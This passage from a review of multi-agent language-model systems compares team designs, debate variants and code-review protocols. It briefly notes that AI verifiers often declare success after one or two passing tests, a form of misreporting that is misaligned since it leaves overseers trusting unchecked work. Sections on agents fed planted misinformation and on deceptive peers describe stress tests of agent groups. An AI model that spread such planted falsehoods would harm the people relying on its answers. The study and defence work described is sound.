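| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |

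Decentralised teams scored highest on BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%) and Workbench (66.4%). On PlanCraft, the best teams were hybrid, but their 34.6% was still far below a single agent's score.

The financial tasks divide naturally. One worker can read news and regulation, another can read company filings, and a third can assess the effects on operations, before the orchestrator combines their findings. But independent teams gained about 20 points, compared with 28 for centralised teams, so most of the benefit came from running several agents in parallel.

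PlanCraft tasks have few separable parts. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the ingredients and crafted the item in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and one to craft the item. The first two jobs used up budget without making the third easier. Sharing information reduced the damage from splitting this task, but a single agent still did better.

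These results don't count against independent voting, because the independent teams didn't vote. The evidence is also limited for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where each combination of model and design attempted only 20 tasks, with a typical uncertainty of about 20 percentage points in either direction.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule held in 15 of the 16 cases they checked on the last two benchmarks, though decentralised teams on Workbench are an exception. They call it their most robust finding, but the effect that passed their strictest statistical tests is only that scores are higher on tasks where single agents already do well. The evidence that extra agents help less on those tasks was weaker, and they describe it as a directional pattern.

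#### What "error amplification" means

Other papers cite this study as finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised agents 4.4 times. The study's current version separates two measures that are easy to confuse.

Task-level amplification, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, is about 1.1 to 1.3. Trace-level amplification uses the tokens in each run's records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is 1.0 for a single agent, 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for independent teams.

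A single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time in the study's summary figures, so it failed 53.4% of the time. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, which is 1.18 times the single agent's rate, not 17 times.

The trace-level figures are also hard to interpret. The study reports no coordination failures among independent agents, since they have nothing to coordinate, yet these agents score highest on a measure of the work such failures cause. Trace-level amplification did not significantly predict success by itself once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.66). The success rates in the table are better evidence of how much isolation hurt performance.

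### Why isolated workers build parts that don't fit

An aggregator can choose among agents' answers to the same question, but when each agent builds a different part of one product, it needs all the parts, and they have to work together. Suppose one agent writes a function that returns customers in pages of fifty, numbered from zero, and another writes code that prints each page, starting from page one. Each piece looks reasonable alone, but the combined program skips the first fifty customers.

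The risk of incompatible work grows with the number of choices that the instructions leave open. If two workers independently make the same choice 90% of the time, they will match on all of five such choices 59% of the time, and on all of twenty 12% of the time. Copies of one model that share habits, such as how they number pages, are more likely to write compatible code, though the same habits make them poor independent reviewers.

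Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gives an example in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. A lead agent splits the job of cloning the mobile game Flappy Bird between two workers. The one building the background misunderstands its task and makes it look like Super Mario Bros., while the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two parts.

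Giving both workers the original request may prevent the misunderstanding, but it doesn't settle decisions that come up during the work. The bird and the background might still have clashing visual styles, because neither worker can see what the other is drawing. Yan argues that agents should share full records of their work rather than individual messages, since every action reflects unstated decisions. The simplest way to do this is to have one agent do everything in sequence. For jobs too long for one context, Yan suggests having another model condense the history into key details and decisions.

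Clear boundaries also matter when agents only gather information. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that originally gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then gave every worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. This requires sharing much less text than giving workers each other's full histories, but it works only if the lead agent can foresee how the tasks might overlap.

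### What developers recommend

In June 2025, the two companies seemed to disagree about sharing context. Yan advised developers to rule out by default any design that didn't share full context, while Anthropic presented separate contexts as an advantage. In Anthropic's system, worker agents explore different parts of a question in parallel and return condensed findings to a lead agent. Separate contexts make each worker less dependent on the path another has taken, and let the system read more text than a single context can hold.

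Anthropic reported that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. In one task, the agents had to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the search and found them, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

The comparison doesn't show how much isolation contributed. Anthropic says its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about 4 times for agents in general. It also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. A single agent with the same token budget would have been a fairer comparison, though it might have run out of context.

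In their disagreement, Anthropic and Yan were mostly discussing different kinds of work. Anthropic warned that separate agents don't suit tasks that need shared context or have many dependencies, and said that most coding has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. Yan approved of how Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used subagents at the time. These subagents usually answered a specific question and wrote no code, so the details of their search didn't fill the main agent's context.

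Anthropic's later guidance, *Building multi-agent systems*, is more cautious about adding agents. It advises developers to start with a single agent and to divide work by the information each part needs rather than by job title. An agent that builds a feature should usually write its tests too, since it already knows the details. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. This advice goes against the default division of labour in role-based pipelines, but the page gives no accuracy figures for the experiment.

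The same guidance recommends separation when an agent needs little background. Two agents can research Asian and European markets without reading each other's notes, or build two components once they have an exact description of how the components will connect. A verifier can test finished code against its requirements without knowing how another agent wrote it. But Anthropic warns that verifiers often declare success after one or two tests pass, so their instructions should require them to run the full set of tests and try inputs that ought to fail.

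Cognition has also moved toward selective isolation. Yan (2026) says in *Multi-Agents* that the designs that now work have one agent make changes while others supply information or judgment. Cognition's code reviewer works best when it shares no context beforehand with Devin, the coding agent. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, and Yan classes about 58% of these bugs as severe. Devin then uses the user's instructions to decide which findings to act on.

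Yan attributes the reviewer's success partly to its shorter context and partly to its freedom to question instructions that the coding agent had accepted. The essay gives neither a false-alarm rate nor results for a reviewer with shared context, so readers can't check how much starting without the coding agent's context helped. Yan also assumes that training is now good enough for biases shared by two copies of a model to matter little, but the correlated errors measured among copies of one model are a reason to doubt this.

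For other jobs, Cognition still has its agents share a great deal of information. When the developers of Devin, its commercial product, let one model consult another about a hard problem, they found it best to pass on the full context, because a partial account could leave out what the adviser needed. They have also let a managing agent assign parts of a large job to other agents. The managers sometimes assumed that their workers knew things nobody had told them, and workers didn't pass on discoveries that mattered to the rest of the team unless developers added ways for them to do so. Agents in the hidden-profile tasks failed to share information in the same way.

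### Bias in the agents and bias in the reader

Some debates are meant to inform a person rather than to produce an answer. Such a debate succeeds if it improves that person's judgment, even if it doesn't make any agent more accurate.

*Argumentative Experience* (2024) studied how people respond to debates among personas, characters that a language model plays with different points of view. Participants stated their attitudes on topics such as abortion bans and the colonisation of space, then used both a baseline search system and the debate system. The researchers tracked their eye movements and clicks, and later asked them to describe their thinking. The study found that the debates reduced participants' confirmation bias. It measured people's attention and beliefs, so it is not evidence that agents become less biased when they read one another's output.

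Debate may also help people judge factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19 after either reading a debate or consulting a single AI adviser. With debate, their judgments were more accurate and their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. This held even for people with strong prior beliefs. The participants were English speakers in the United States, and the researchers note that results may differ outside a controlled setting.

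Neither finding establishes whether the agents need to communicate with each other. Compared with a single adviser, a debate adds a second viewpoint and also lets the agents respond to each other. Two isolated agents could also present both sides if each wrote the best case for one position. Giving these separately written cases to a third group of readers would show how much the exchange itself adds.

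## Can agents share evidence without spreading bias?

The agents choosing a programmer needed one another's facts about Ana but not their votes for Ben. Several recent systems let agents communicate but withhold or delay part of what they would normally tell one another.

| Design | What it withholds | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymised debate | Which agent wrote each answer | Throughout |
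| Debate with confidence scores | Nothing (it adds a score to each answer) | Not applicable |
| Adaptive debate | Peers' responses | Until the first agent is unsure |
| Epistemic Context Learning | The current question and answers | While an agent assesses its peers' records |
| Layered analysis | Other analysts' conclusions | Until an integrator combines the reports |
| Blind-first review | Other reviewers' findings | Until each reviewer has recorded a verdict |

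### Hiding who wrote each answer

In an ordinary debate prompt, an agent reads its own last answer under the words "This was your most recent opinion" and its peers' answers under a separate heading. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed these labels and listed all the answers in random order under one heading, a change that requires no training.

They measured its effect on cases where an agent and its peer had given different answers. Conformity is how often the agent then adopts the peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it repeats its own. The conformity–obstinacy gap is the first rate minus the second, so a positive gap means that agents favour their peers. The researchers extended their earlier counting model of debate by letting an agent give its peer's answer a different weight from its own:

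gap = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (peer's weight − own weight)] / total belief after the update

Suppose two identical agents each have 7 counts for "faulty" and 3 for "sound", but one happens to answer "faulty" and the other "sound". Each agent adds both answers to its counts, and its gap is the share for the peer's answer minus the share for its own. If every answer has a weight of 1, the gaps are −4/12 and +4/12, which average zero. If both agents give the peer's answer a weight of 3, the gaps become −2/14 and +6/14, and the average rises to 0.14. In this model, a nonzero average gap among identical agents therefore comes from the labels that mark answers as an agent's own or a peer's.

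Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions, with each agent reading one peer's answer. On professional medicine questions from MMLU, Qwen2.5-32B agents with labels adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept their own in 19.2%, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, and the gap fell to 0.024. Labels shifted agents toward their peers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. But removing them did not always bring the gap close to zero. Llama-3.1-8B's gap on the medicine questions went from 0.151 to −0.157.

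Part of the shift may come from the prompts' wording rather than from identity. Both prompts include an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions", but in the ordinary prompt this phrase comes directly after the peers' answers and seems to refer only to them. In the anonymised prompt it also covers the agent's own answer. This difference might help explain why Batra and colleagues found the opposite, that labelling an answer as the agent's own made it more influential.

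#### Less bias, but similar accuracy

On the medicine questions, anonymity reduced Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful flips by 64.3% and its rate of helpful flips by only 14.9%. That favours anonymity on questions where the agents disagree, but Choi and colleagues report that overall accuracy stayed largely unchanged across the four tests for the three models they compared. They also prove that the martingale property holds in their model even when the weights are unequal, so equalising the weights shouldn't be expected to raise accuracy.

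A gap of zero is a sign of impartiality but not of good judgment, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between its own answer and its peer's would also have one.

One printed debate shows how anonymity can keep an agent from abandoning a correct answer. The agent correctly attributed an infant's diarrhoea to a temporary lack of the enzyme that digests lactose. Its peer's reasoning also favoured lactose intolerance, but its final line chose fructose intolerance. The agent repeated its correct argument and then adopted the peer's wrong option. In the anonymised version, it kept the right one. The researchers also examined five cases in which Llama agents abandoned a correct answer only under anonymity. In four, the agent weighed the responses equally and was persuaded by a flawed one.

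Hiding names could also hide real expertise. With Qwen2.5-7B, anonymity reduced conformity by a third, whether the other agent had the role of a doctor or a general assistant. But both roles scored about 80% on the test, so the doctor role had no extra expertise for anonymity to hide.

### Adding diversity and confidence

Anonymity can't help if every agent starts with the same wrong answer, and it doesn't give better answers more influence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Before the debate, its program samples ten answers instead of five and keeps five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. During the debate, each agent attaches a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer.

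The wider choice raised the share of questions with at least one correct opening answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's increase is surprisingly large because its average number of different answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. Almost three-quarters of the added answers would have had to be correct.

Selecting for variety also discards information about how common each answer was. Suppose six of the ten samples give the correct answer and the other four each give a different wrong answer. A vote on all ten would pick the correct answer, but the most varied set of five contains each answer once, so a vote on that set would tie.

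#### Why informative confidence helps

Zhu and colleagues changed the counting model so that an answer adds more to a reader's belief when the agent giving it is more confident. In this example, the agent with 7 counts for the right verdict and 3 for the wrong one reads answers from two peers that are each right 70% of the time. The table shows its average belief in the right verdict after one round.

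| Weight of a right answer | Weight of a wrong answer | Average belief (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 71.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 70.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 68.6 |

Debate makes the group more accurate on average if right answers tend to come with higher confidence, and less accurate if wrong answers do. If all agents are equally overconfident, their confidence scores make no difference.

Before training, the models' confidence scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On a set of hard questions, a right answer received a higher score than a wrong one 57.6% of the time for Qwen and 64.4% for Llama, where chance would give 50%. So the researchers trained the models, first to give scores that matched their accuracy and then to use other agents' scores when revising. The first stage raised these figures to 75.4% and 76.3%, but stated confidence still differed from actual accuracy by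 15 to 17 percentage points on average.

The next table averages the published scores over six tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Vote on opening answers | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate with diverse opening answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Both changes | 76.0 | 70.8 |

The combined method beat a vote by about two points, but the comparison favours it because it had ten opening samples, several rounds of debate and extra training, none of which the vote had. A better control is a group with the same diverse start whose agents learned to choose the best answer without confidence scores. That group averaged 74.0% with Qwen and about 70% with Llama, which suggests that the confidence scores added roughly two points with Qwen and one with Llama.

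Training agents to use confidence scores also led some to stop discussing their peers' reasoning and write only a final answer. The researchers then rewarded phrases such as "I agree", "convinced" and "skeptical", but an agent can earn that reward without weighing any evidence. The method also depends on the scores staying informative on new kinds of tasks, and the tests covered only question answering in English.

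### Debating only when an agent is unsure

Yoa and colleagues implemented their proposal for selective debate in a system called LASE. One agent, the leader, first answers alone. The program then checks the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of the final answer. If any token was improbable, or the probability was spread over many alternatives, the program prompts a critic to challenge the answer. If the leader's revised answer is still uncertain, the leader receives input from a supporting agent and then, if necessary, from an expert. The table shows the results for Gemini-2.0-Flash on 500 competition math problems.

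| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0 | 700 |
| Vote of seven | 86.4 | 5,200 |
| Debate among three agents | 74.8 | 11,800 |
| LASE | 87.2 | 1,100 |
| Vote of five LASE runs | 88.0 | 5,400 |

LASE beat the vote among seven plain answers by four questions out of 500 and used about a fifth as many tokens. When token use was roughly equal, five LASE runs beat the seven plain answers by eight questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, LASE scored 74.2% and the vote scored 73.8%. The evidence that LASE uses fewer tokens is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

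The trigger was informative but far from perfect. Across both models, answers were correct 85.5% of the time when their least likely token had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when it was below 0.50. About one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and LASE sends few such answers to a peer, so peers rarely have a chance to correct these errors.

In LASE, the leader forms its first judgment without seeing its peers' responses. Each peer reads the leader's answer before writing its own, as the Verifier did in Song's pipeline, so the leader can still bias them. A designer could have the peers answer the question before seeing the leader's answer, but this would use more tokens.

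### Judging peers by their record

Anonymous debate also prevents agents from using a peer's past answers to decide how much to trust it. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the peers' identities and trains agents to make this judgment.

The researchers first checked whether agents use a record of their peers' past accuracy. Small models read five earlier rounds in which one peer was always right and the other always wrong, followed by both peers' responses to a new question. After training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 86.5% on math problems when it could read the peers' reasoning. When the previously reliable peer was wrong on the new question and the unreliable one was right, accuracy fell only to 81.1%, so the agent was mostly judging the new responses and ignoring the record. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy dropped to 48.7%.

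Epistemic Context Learning separates the two judgments:

1. The agent reads only the record of earlier rounds and writes a short profile of each peer's reliability. It can't see the current question or the peers' answers to it.
2. The agent reads the profile, the question and the current answers, then gives its own.

Training rewards the agent for naming the most reliable peer in the first step and for answering correctly in the second. Separating the steps was essential. In the version of the math test where peers gave answers without reasoning, ordinary training led to 73.0% accuracy. Adding the reward for naming the reliable peer, while still showing everything at once, lowered accuracy to 62.2%, because agents learned to guess that peer from the current answers. Accuracy was 81.1% with two steps.

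#### Deceptive peers and honest ones

The main tests used four peers and compared the method with agents that read the same responses without the record. In the adversarial version, one peer defended the correct answer and three defended wrong ones with small planted errors. On MMLU-Pro, with the peers' reasoning visible, the method raised accuracy from 78.9% to 90.0% for a trained Qwen3-4B and from 82.2% to 87.8% for GPT-5.2 without training. With only the peers' answers visible, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 90% to 100%.

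The gains were smaller when the peers were four honest models of different ability. GPT-5.2 improved from 85.6% to 86.7% on MMLU-Pro, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 92.5% to 85.0% on GPQA. The MMLU-Pro test set had only 90 questions and the GPQA set only 40, so GPT-5.2 gained just one correct answer, and Gemini 3 Pro needed only four more than before to reach its perfect score.

Relying on a peer's track record is risky if the peer's reliability changes. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the reliable and unreliable peers in tests of their method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. The main experiments also always included one strong peer. In a real code review, the agent with the best record might miss the paging bug along with everyone else.

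### When some agents have read something false

An honest agent can spread an error it picked up from a misleading document. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to some of the agents in a group of three and told none of them that it might be unreliable. They tested three open-weight models on questions about everyday reasoning, facts and moral judgment.

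A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant or empty text usually lowered it by six points or less. The debates used only passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading, and these were even more harmful.

Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a vote among three isolated agents. The same number of agents had read the passage in both conditions. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 points worse, because the other two agents outvoted the misinformed one when isolated but sometimes adopted its answer when debating.

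With two or three misinformed agents, debate often did better, by up to 24 points when the agents ended with a vote. This benefit can't come only from hearing a well-informed peer, since it also appeared when all three had read the false passage. The isolated agents answered only once, so part of the gain may come from the debating agents having another attempt.

The falsehood spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with its peers so often, in 50% to 93% of pairings, compared with 7% to 39% for pairs of uninformed agents. When an uninformed agent disagreed with the misinformed one, it was no more likely to adopt that agent's answer than the answer of any other peer it disagreed with.

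Useful information also spreads through debate. On the everyday-reasoning questions, giving a helpful passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three. Giving a false passage to one agent caused only 25% to 28% of the loss from misinforming all three. Blocking all communication on that task would therefore protect agents from some errors but also deprive them of helpful facts.

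#### A warning in the prompt

A one-sentence warning that the material might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when agents voted, and up to 28 points under the consensus procedure, in which the last speaker's answer counted as the group's. When the information was true, Becker and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy from the warning under voting. But each debate test had fewer than 200 questions, so a loss of a few points could have gone undetected.

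In Brown and colleagues' experiment, a similar instruction telling judges not to defer to earlier verdicts also made them correct fewer of their own mistakes. A team that adds a warning should therefore test it with accurate documents as well as false ones. Becker and colleagues also tested a verifier, but they recommend the warning as a cheap first defence.

### Separate analysts and one integrator

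In the layered design from Song's *Cross-Context Verification*, three analysts share raw data but not interpretations, and an integrator combines their reports. In a code review, each analyst could receive the same function, requirements and test output. If only one report mentions twenty missing customers, the integrator sees that difference before the analysts have a chance to agree with one another.

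The integrator is the weak point because it sees the data only through other agents' conclusions. It could side with two confident approvals, or accept every finding as Song's Director did. Access to the test output would let it check the disputed claim about 120 customers. The analysts may also make the same errors if they all run on one model.

Song did not compare this design with one in which the analysts could read each other's conclusions, so the study can't show that withholding conclusions reduced bias or made the final report more accurate. A direct test would give two groups of analysts the same records, let only one group share conclusions, and score both final reports against known answers.

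### A protocol for one code review

The following illustrative protocol applies several of these ideas to the paging function. None of the studies above tested it as a whole.

1. **Prepare the material.** The user opens three new sessions with memory turned off. Each reviewer receives the function and the requirement that every customer must appear on a page. None receives the author's reasoning or the sample file of 100 customers. At least one reviewer runs on a different model from the others.
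2. **Collect blind judgments.** Each reviewer records a verdict, a confidence score and at least one test, with the result that the requirement implies. Reviewer A judges the function faulty and proposes a list of 120 customers, which should fill three pages. Reviewer B judges it sound and proposes 100 customers, which should fill two. Reviewer C judges it faulty and claims that an empty list makes it crash.
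3. **Run the tests.** An ordinary program runs all three. The list of 120 produces two pages and omits the last twenty customers. The list of 100 produces two pages, as expected. The empty list produces no pages and no crash, so C's claim is wrong.
4. **Exchange the evidence.** Every reviewer receives the inputs, expected results and actual results in random order. The program withholds names, verdicts, confidence scores and the number of reviewers on each side.
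5. **Record each change.** Reviewers give a final verdict and cite the test that supports it. B changes from "sound" to "faulty" because of the 120 customers. C keeps its verdict but replaces its reason. If a reviewer changes its verdict without citing a test, the program keeps the original and flags the change for a person.
6. **Decide.** A repeatable failure to meet the written requirement settles the matter, even if most reviewers approve the function. Reviewers vote only on points that no test can settle, such as whether the code is easy to read.

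The team can use the saved judgments to compare the blind vote with the final one and count harmful and helpful changes. To learn how many of those changes the evidence caused, the team could sometimes ask reviewers to reconsider without showing them any test results.

Batra and colleagues found that agents often settle on a new answer before they write any reasoning, so when an agent cites a test, the test may not be what changed its answer. The citation does give a person something to check. Withholding verdicts doesn't fully hide an agent's opinion, because a failing test suggests that its author suspected a bug.

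The exchange can also make reviewers more confident in a faulty function. If they test only 50, 100 and 150 customers, all three will read a list of successful results. The program can reduce this risk by adding inputs that no reviewer chose, such as 1, 49 and 51 customers.
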